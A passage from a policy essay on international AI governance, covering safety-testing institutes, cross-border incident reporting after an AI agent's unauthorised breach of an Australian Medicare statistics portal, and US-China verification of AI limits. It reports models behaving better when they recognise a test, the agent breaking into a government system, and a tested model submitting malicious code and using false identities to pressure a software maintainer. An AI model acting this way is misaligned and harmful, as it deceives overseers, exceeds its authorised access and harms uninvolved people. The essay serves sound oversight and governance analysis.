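Accreditation could provide some of this trust. An outside body would check an institute's security and staff, then give it a model with known results and see whether it could reproduce them. The 2024 pilot accidentally included a similar test when Singapore's first score turned out to be wrong.

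Finally, the model should not be able to tell that it is being tested. In the third exercise, an agent asked to invent an identity and apply for a social security number complied, but called the task a simulation and advised using such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to recognise that its environment was artificial. Since then, developers and outside evaluators have reported that newer models more often mention that they are being tested, and some experiments suggest that models behave better when they believe they are. A good test result may therefore not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

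This conflicts with the wish for common methods. Two institutes can compare results most easily on a published test, but a model is also most likely to recognise a published test. The institutes could use published tests to check each other's competence and a changing set of private, realistic tests for decisions about release.

### The internet as a model

In September 2026 more than thirty countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for mandatory testing before release and for governments to explore a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but has doubts about the institution. He argues that too few people outside the companies can understand and challenge frontier models, and that governments should build that ability in many places and then connect it.

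Komaitis uses the internet as his example because no single body runs it. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the technical standards, regional registries distribute the numbers that identify networks, and ICANN, a non-profit corporation, coordinates domain names. Security developed in the same way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between machines, disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was disorganised. Countries and companies then formed their own emergency teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began connecting them so they could warn one another.

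For AI, this would mean institutes sharing standards, incident reports and controlled access to models, with accreditation for those that handle the most sensitive models. Komaitis argues that a researcher in Nairobi may notice a danger that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. The Kenyan fraud tasks support his argument, but they also show that local knowledge does not bring control over the test. Such control would require the changes that Adan and colleagues propose.

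The analogy with the internet is weaker on enforcement. A network that ignores the internet's technical standards cannot exchange traffic with the others, so its owner has an immediate reason to follow them, whereas a developer who ignores a safety test still has a working model. The internet has also always been partly centralised. Every domain name must be unique, so somebody has to keep the master list, and the American government supervised that function until 2016. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and does not want to copy the internet's institutions. His comparison with emergency teams is the most convincing, because the owner of a computer with a security flaw usually wants to hear about it, although a developer about to release a profitable model may not want to hear about its flaws.

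### Access by permission

In early September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. No British law required it to do so. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until the United States had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month.

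The American government soon dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that the institute would keep its early access, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that either the developer or its home government could shut out one of the best-equipped institutes in the network. The United States also relies on consent at home, where the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that the White House completed in August is voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

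Even with access, most institutes could only advise. If all ten found a model dangerous, no network rule would require any of them to act or the developer to wait.

### The missing powers

The five questions show how much governments would have to add before they could enforce the results of a joint test.

| Question | The network now | What national law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules? | Members agree on methods but need not use them | A duty to apply the common tests, with a limit for each danger |
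| Who inspects? | Institutes, mostly with the developer's consent | A right to test models before release, including versions without safeguards |
| Who decides on breach? | Nobody | A duty on the home regulator to answer another member's finding by a deadline, with reasons |
| Who imposes the cost? | Nobody, though the AI Office can act under EU law | Power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model and to fine its developer |
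| Can a member leave? | Yes, it can simply stop taking part | Nothing, though members could give better market access to those that stay |

Institutes would also need legal permission to send confidential results abroad, and staff who leaked them would have to face penalties. Without these rules, a developer could reasonably object that a right to test in one country exposes its secrets in nine others.

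None of these powers requires an authority above the states. The duty to answer a finding would come with deadlines like those in European data protection law, but without that law's majority vote. A home regulator could therefore still reject the evidence, but it would have to do so openly. Other members could then use their own powers to keep the model off their markets, as aviation authorities used theirs to ground the 737 MAX.

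A country could introduce some of this alone. Britain, for example, could bar companies from selling a frontier model to British customers until its institute has tested the model. If it had done so before September, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to press the White House to relent. But no British law can stop the American government from forbidding an American company to hand over a model. To prevent that, Britain would need a change in American law or a promise from the American government.

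## Incidents that cross borders: who must be told

When an AI model does damage outside its developer's country, the government of the affected country needs to hear about it quickly, whether or not it has any power over the developer. Warnings take little effort to send and take no authority away from anyone, so they should be among the easiest things for a network of regulators to arrange. Yet in 2026, news of one such incident took three months to get from OpenAI's computers to the Australian prime minister's office.

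### Ninety-two days

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal at Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later released.

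OpenAI does not seem to have noticed the breach at the time. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody dealt with the message for almost 36 hours, and staff took until 15 September to confirm that the portal had a flaw. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 23 September, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

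News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI's records first show that it knew about the breach after 54 days. It took another 29 days to write to anyone in Australia, and the news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but not for those last nine days. The Australian institute belongs to the international testing network, but its membership did not help it hear sooner.

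OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, where the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident.

### Laws written for victims

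Australia already had laws on reporting cyber incidents, but they mostly put the duty on the organisation that suffers the incident. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that loses control of personal information must tell the people concerned if the loss is likely to cause them serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a cyberattack within 12 hours if it has a significant impact. These laws were written on the assumption that the intruder is a criminal or a spy, who will not report anything.

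The June intruder was software run by a company that had a security team and knew what had happened weeks before the victim did. No Australian law seems to have required the company to disclose the incident. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

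The government ordered a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered AI companies' duties to notify and cooperate, as well as the government's own procedures. It also linked the review to Australia's work on common global standards for reporting incidents. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it kept the full report secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

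The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement that came with them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. Albanese promised a law requiring frontier AI companies operating in Australia to notify the government rapidly of incidents, allow independent evaluation of their models, and maintain security controls during development and after release. A new regulator would impose "significant penalties" on companies that did not comply, and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that the government plans to introduce the law in 2027.

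Such a law would cover development, so it could apply to an internal agent like the one that broke into the portal, which the EU's AI Act may not do. But like the AI Act, it would have little power over a foreign developer with no local customers.

### When the tester causes the incident

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual restrictions on hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

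UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when staff replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often, although its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so awareness of the test may partly explain their better conduct. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

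The developer, Anthropic, was American, the tester was a British government body, and a software project can have users anywhere. A reporting law that applies only to developers would not cover this case, because Anthropic was not running the test. Australia's plan has the same gap if its own institute evaluates models under the new law and only companies have to report. Whoever is running the model at the time, including a government, should have to report the incident. Governments would then have to admit their own mistakes to other governments, and states have had a treaty on doing so for forty years.

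### What states promised after Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, and Swedish officials worked out that the contamination came from the east. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening in a statement of a few sentences.

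The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was in force six months and one day after the Chernobyl explosion. Negotiators worked this fast partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross into another state and matter for safety there. The state responsible must notify the IAEA and any countries that may be affected "forthwith", giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then pass on what it knows about the cause, the size of the release and the weather, and answer other states' questions promptly. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps the list and forwards messages.

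The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. It gives the IAEA no right to investigate an accident that a state denies. A party can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of these procedures when it joins. More than 130 states and organisations have joined, probably because it requires so little of them.

States have kept the promise best when they could not hide the accident. Japan contacted the IAEA within hours of the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima power station in March 2011, although a week later the agency's director general flew to Tokyo to ask for fuller and faster information. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. The IAEA asked its members where it came from, but none acknowledged a release. Researchers traced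 the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at Mayak, but Russia denied having had an accident. The amounts were too small to endanger health in the rest of Europe, so the convention may not have applied. After an explosion at a Russian naval test site killed at least five people in August 2019, several Russian stations in an international monitoring network stopped sending data.

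In two of these cases, Chernobyl and the ruthenium cloud, foreign instruments detected radioactive releases that a government had not disclosed. An AI incident usually leaves only computer records, which the victim might not examine and the developer might not share. Services Australia apparently learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's email. An AI version of the convention would therefore depend more on honest reporting than the original does.

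### Reports to Brussels and Sacramento

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines for the first report. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

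The Medicare breach probably did not meet this definition, since OpenAI found no sign that personal data was involved. The Act may also exempt internal training and evaluation, which the agent was part of. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may clarify the exemption. Even a report that met every requirement would have gone to Brussels, not Canberra. The AI Office may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have an arrangement to protect it.

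California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, also does not oblige anyone to tell the country where an incident does damage. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California may pass the reports to the federal government. The definition of an incident includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Otherwise, it mostly requires injury, death or a catastrophe.

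In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a common framework for reporting incidents. It has 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it, but governments do not have to adopt it. A shared form is also less useful if countries differ on which incidents belong on it, because nobody reports an event that the local law does not count.

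### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, the day before Australia announced its plans, governments and companies signed a declaration in which they were "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories a day later:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
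- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

An earlier list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names only six governments, along with the Japanese company Sakana AI and four research and civil society groups. The Canadian text describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. Its priorities are transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification". Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Australia.

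Some of the promises are fairly definite. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use, which is when the Medicare breach occurred. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The wording on incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and warning signs. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline, lists no contact points and does not define which incidents must be reported. The French safety group CeSIA considers that it lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris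 Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is fair, but the IAEA's 1985 guidelines lacked teeth too, and they gave negotiators a starting text when an accident made governments willing to sign an agreement.

### What faster notice would change

If Australia had been entitled to notice within five days of discovery, at a contact point staffed day and night, OpenAI would have had to warn it by 17 August. The prime minister's office could have known that day instead of on 19 September. Governments could arrange this without a central authority having to approve anything. They would need a short agreement and a list of telephone numbers, and each country would write the duty into its own law.

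The warning would still have come 59 days after the break-in, because OpenAI took 54 days to find it. A deadline that starts at discovery can reward a company for not looking. The law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, as Australia's proposed security controls might. Only a regulator with access to the company could check that the developer was doing so.

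Fear of punishment is another reason developers may not report incidents. A developer that reports that its agent broke into a computer may be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. Australia will have to reconcile two of the recommendations made there. One is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. The other is to consider protecting companies that disclose incidents, much as existing rules limit how the government can use what a company volunteers about a cyberattack.

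Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly reduce penalties for incidents that companies report promptly, increase them for incidents that companies conceal, and protect whistleblowers to make concealment riskier.

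None of this works if a government wants to keep an incident secret. Officials have good reasons to withhold details for a while, since much of the most useful information, such as how an agent got into a system, would also help an attacker. But they can easily withhold it for too long. If the agent belongs to an army or an intelligence service, secrecy law may forbid anyone from reporting the incident at all. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but each government decides what to send through it.

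No one has the job of investigating AI incidents that cross borders. OpenAI searched its own records, and Australia reviewed its own procedures. Britain's institute examined the model it had been testing, and Anthropic examined the model it had built. Under the aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may send representatives. Ethiopia led the inquiry into the 737 MAX crash of 2019, and American investigators took part. The two countries disagreed about the crew's role, and the Americans published their objections, so outsiders could compare the two accounts.

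States could agree on the same rule for AI without creating an international investigator. The injured country would lead the investigation, and the developer's home government would promise to secure the company's records and let foreign investigators see them. But Ethiopia had the wreckage on its own soil, while Australia had only the records of its own servers. An American company held the evidence of what the agent was trying to do and what OpenAI knew.

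## The United States and China: an agreement with no authority above it

Most of the developers that a serious agreement would have to restrain will be in the United States or China, as will the evidence about most AI incidents. The two countries' presidents have discussed AI at summits since 2023, and in 2026 they agreed that their governments would keep talking and would warn each other when something goes badly wrong. Any agreement on limits would have to survive without a higher authority to enforce it, because no court or agency can overrule either government.

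### What is in writing

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments added an alert system during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Each then published its own list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"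 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese list doesn't use it.

Neither text limits what anyone may train or release, and neither defines an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's records, the US government would decide for itself whether the break-in was serious enough to report. The nuclear convention that followed Chernobyl is also weak, but it lists what a state must report.

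The talks do have more political backing than earlier ones did. SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that Joe Biden and Xi discussed AI only on the sidelines of Pacific summits, where most of the participants were diplomats. The meetings in Beijing and Washington were summits in their own right, and trade officials and the heads of technology companies took part. Trade officials can offer concessions such as chips or lower tariffs in return for restraint, but they do not run either country's military programmes.

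### What officials say was agreed

Accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen describe more cooperation than any published text does. In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would resemble the work of the national AI institutes, whose network China has never joined. But this was Bessent's hope for the dialogue, and neither government has published a commitment to it.

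The presidents met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. It does not list this among the points the two sides agreed on. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

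The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's account of the meeting does not mention this, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts.

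Trump rejected global AI rules at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had just imposed new restrictions on AI chips, which analysts saw as a test of its truce with China (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)). For now, a modest agreement between the two governments looks more likely than a global authority.

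### What each could enforce at home

A government can keep a promise about AI only if it can make its own developers comply. As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

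- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

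The SAFE AI Act would do the most to make an American promise believable in Beijing. A rule about release does not cover a model that the developer keeps for its own research or secretly supplies to the army, which is the kind a rival government would fear most. Evaluators inside the company might see such a model, and a limit on capabilities would apply to it unless the law exempted military work.

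Until Congress acts, the president can pressure companies informally, as the White House did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. It soon dropped that request, and a future president could drop a promise to China just as easily. Even a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, would not guarantee that later presidents keep the promise, because presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without asking Congress.

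Since August 2023, China has legally required companies that offer generative AI services able to influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they have the same gap as a rule about release. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If "whole life cycle" includes training, the new rules could close the gap.

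The Chinese government can also restrain a company without a new law, and the company would have little hope of stopping it in court. This may make Chinese enforcement faster than American enforcement, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to trust. If Washington secretly exempted a favoured developer, a lawsuit, a congressional inquiry or a newspaper might reveal it, but such exposure is much less likely in China.

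### When cheating pays

Suppose both governments promise to keep AI training below some limit. If one cheats, the only penalty is that the other stops complying too. Game theorists model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a short calculation shows how quickly each side would have to detect cheating to deter it.

Divide time into equal periods. In each period a government receives one of three payoffs:

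- **R**, while both sides keep the agreement;
- **T**, while it cheats and the other side has not noticed;
- **P**, after the agreement has broken down and both race.

Cheating is tempting, so T is greater than R, and a race is worse for both sides than restraint, so R is greater than P. Governments care less about later payoffs than about immediate ones. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. A payoff one period away counts for d times its value, a payoff two periods away for d<sup>2</sup> times, and so on. The other side discovers cheating after k periods.

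A government that always keeps the agreement receives R in every period, which is worth

R + dR + d<sup>2</sup>R + … = R / (1 − d).

A government that cheats receives T for k periods and P in every period after that. This is worth

T(1 − d<sup>k</sup>) / (1 − d) + d<sup>k</sup>P / (1 − d).

Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives

R ≥ T − d<sup>k</sup>(T − P),

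and rearranging gives

d<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The fraction on the right compares what a cheater gains before discovery with how far its payoff falls afterwards. The left side shrinks with every period the cheating stays hidden.

If d = 0.9, R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9<sup>6</sup> is about 0.53 and 0.9<sup>7</sup> about 0.48, the other side must discover the cheating within six periods. If T = 9 instead, the fraction is 6/8, or 0.75, and the limit falls to two periods, because 0.9<sup>2</sup> is 0.81 and 0.9<sup>3</sup> about 0.73. If each period lasts three months, the limits are eighteen months and six months. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure what a lead in AI is worth to a government. But they show that the more decisive a government thinks the technology is, the faster its rival must be able to detect its cheating.

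Inspectors do not discover cheating on a fixed schedule. If they instead have the same chance q of catching it in every period, a similar calculation shows that restraint holds when

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

With the same numbers, inspections need a one-in-nine chance of detecting cheating in each period if T = 5, and a one-in-three chance if T = 9. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if each one will probably miss it, as long as they continue.

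The model also assumes that neither side makes a false accusation. If a mistaken accusation permanently ended an agreement that neither side had broken, both would be worse off, so a real agreement would need a way to ask questions first. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission for this purpose in 1972. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the two countries' treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The treaty survived the dispute without an authority above the two parties to enforce it.

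### A lead that nobody can reverse

The Soviet Union could return to its earlier position by demolishing a half-built radar. But a government that secretly trained a much stronger model might keep its lead even after its rival found out, because it could use the model to speed up its AI research, improve its weapons or break into the rival's networks.

The cheater's payoff after discovery is then L, which is higher than P. If L is at least as large as R, restraint never holds, however quick the inspectors are. With R = 3, T = 5 and L = 4, for example, a cheater gets 5 until the other side finds out and 4 from then on, compared with 3 for keeping its promise, so the threat to resume the race no longer deters it. Discovery helps only if it comes before the lead becomes permanent, while the other side can still stop the training or catch up.

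Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. Rival developers have so far followed one another closely, and a spy can steal a model's weights. But a government may cheat, or break off the agreement first, merely because it believes a permanent lead is possible. If both governments instead thought that a superintelligent model would escape its makers' control, T would fall below R and neither would want to cheat. Each would still want proof that the other shared this fear.

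### What a global authority would change

An international authority could shorten k. Its inspectors would have a right to enter regularly, while spies have to wait for an opportunity. Its findings would also be more convincing to other countries than a rival's accusation, and its experts could rule out some false alarms before they did any damage.

An international authority could do little to penalize either country for cheating. Both have a veto in the Security Council, and no court could collect a fine from either. Other countries could refuse to sell them chips, but the United States controls much of the supply chain and China makes chips of its own. The main penalty for cheating would still come from the other great power, which could resume training or restrict trade without an authority's permission.

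Two rivals can also inspect each other without an authority above them. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Magna, Utah, to check what left the gates. The treaty allowed inspections for thirteen years, until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile. Russia kept denying it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Neither side had the right to inspect the other during this dispute, though inspectors might not have found the missile sooner, since Russia could have built and tested it away from the sites they visited.

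### Counting chips and measuring their work

American and Chinese inspectors would probably begin with records. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so each government could declare how many chips it had made or bought and where they were. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of data centres and compare the chips' serial numbers with the declaration.

Some Chinese buyers hold American chips that US law forbade anyone to sell them, and the US Justice Department has prosecuted smugglers. If China declared all its chips, the register would show American investigators which ones had arrived illegally and who had them, so China might refuse to produce one unless the United States promised not to act on the information. The United States would also need a way to check how many chips China's own factories had made.

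A register shows where the chips are but not what they are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rates how ready each is. The table lists five that would help inspectors monitor computing.

| Mechanism | What inspectors could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Usable now, but misses companies that own their chips |
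| Software that classifies a data centre's activity | Whether its chips are training AI | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large rental | Near-term |
| Power meters and heat images | Where large data centres are, including undeclared ones | Usable now for rough detection |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs research, with no working prototype |

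The classifying software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work, as a cheating government would. Power readings can also mislead, because climate simulations use a lot of electricity too. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead inspectors to mistake other work for AI training.

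Meters built into the chips would be more precise. One proposed design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each tracking an allowance of computation that runs down with use. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100. Another design places a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. It is easier to protect, but one failure would defeat it, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip down. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software.

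According to Ansari's review, such meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be in general use between 2032 and 2034, though older chips without meters might still be running. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari also argues that the meters need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces, as it does with the nuclear agency's seals.

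Each side would have to trust the meter as well. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "back doors", after American legislators proposed making exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied it. An open design that both countries' engineers could examine would help, though each country would still have to check that the factory had followed it. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors, records, power readings and whistleblowers.

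### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear plants for more than thirty years. Both had developed uranium enrichment in secret, Argentina until 1983 and Brazil until 1987. At the time, neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After military rule ended in both countries, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

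Argentina and Brazil each give the agency an inventory of their nuclear material, and inspectors from each country then check the other's sites. Most of the inspectors work for their own country's nuclear bodies and join the agency for particular inspections. They know the technology and have good reason to be thorough, because their own country would be in danger if they missed something. Under a separate agreement in force since 1994, the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects, which reassures countries that might suspect the two neighbours of covering for each other.

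A commission with two members from each country runs the agency, so neither country can outvote the other. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and must notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. As in the calculation above, the penalty for a breach is that the injured side stops complying.

The two countries have also had to protect industrial and military secrets. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, and after months of argument the international inspectors accepted a compromise that let them account for the uranium without fully seeing the machines. Inspectors in an AI data centre could likewise measure how much computation was done without reading the developer's code. Military use is harder to inspect. The agreement allows nuclear-powered submarines, and in 2022 Brazil began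 negotiating with the international agency over how inspectors could check a submarine's fuel without learning how the submarine works.

An American-Chinese version of the Brazilian-Argentine agency would send Chinese inspectors to Texas and American ones to Guizhou. Neither government would have to trust a third party, but each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. The United States and China would also be more tempted to cheat than Brazil and Argentina were, because both still want to lead in AI. By 1991 Brazil and Argentina had largely stopped wanting a bomb to use against each other, so their agency only had to convince each of them that the other meant what it said.

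### The countries outside the pact

Even if the two governments kept their promises, other countries could catch up. Their developers could take a model with published weights and train it further for much less than it cost to build. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models, which developers offer to the public but run only on their own servers. The gap was wider in some fields. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Developers may also have stronger unreleased models, so downloadable models could be further behind the frontier.

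If the United States and China stopped training stronger models today, developers elsewhere could therefore start from a point not far behind. As they caught up, restraint would become less valuable to the two members, which could weaken the pact even if neither had broken it. If R falls from 3 to 2 while T stays at 5 and P at 1, the fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and each side must catch the other's cheating within two periods instead of six. If the gains from cheating also shrink, so that T falls to 4, the limit is three periods.

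The outlook is better than the three-month figure suggests because the two governments could stop their own companies from publishing stronger downloadable models, although they could not recall those already published. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one, from Amazon, was about six months behind the closed models. Developers elsewhere might also slow down without new American and Chinese models to learn from.

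Outsiders would still need chips to develop AI much further. The United States and China could not block the supply alone, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also control parts of the supply chain. A pact would have to include at least these four and any country with large data centres. Their regulators could register chips and report large training runs without an international authority, but their governments would want a say in the limits. They would have little reason to accept rules that Washington and Beijing had written for themselves and could abandon at any time.

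## New bodies proposed in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, governments have proposed several bodies that would give countries outside an American-Chinese pact some say over AI. The names of these bodies don't reliably indicate what they could do. China's "World" organisation does not include the United States or any European Union country, and Britain's "Compact" is so far only a plan for a negotiation.

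### A Chinese organisation open to any state

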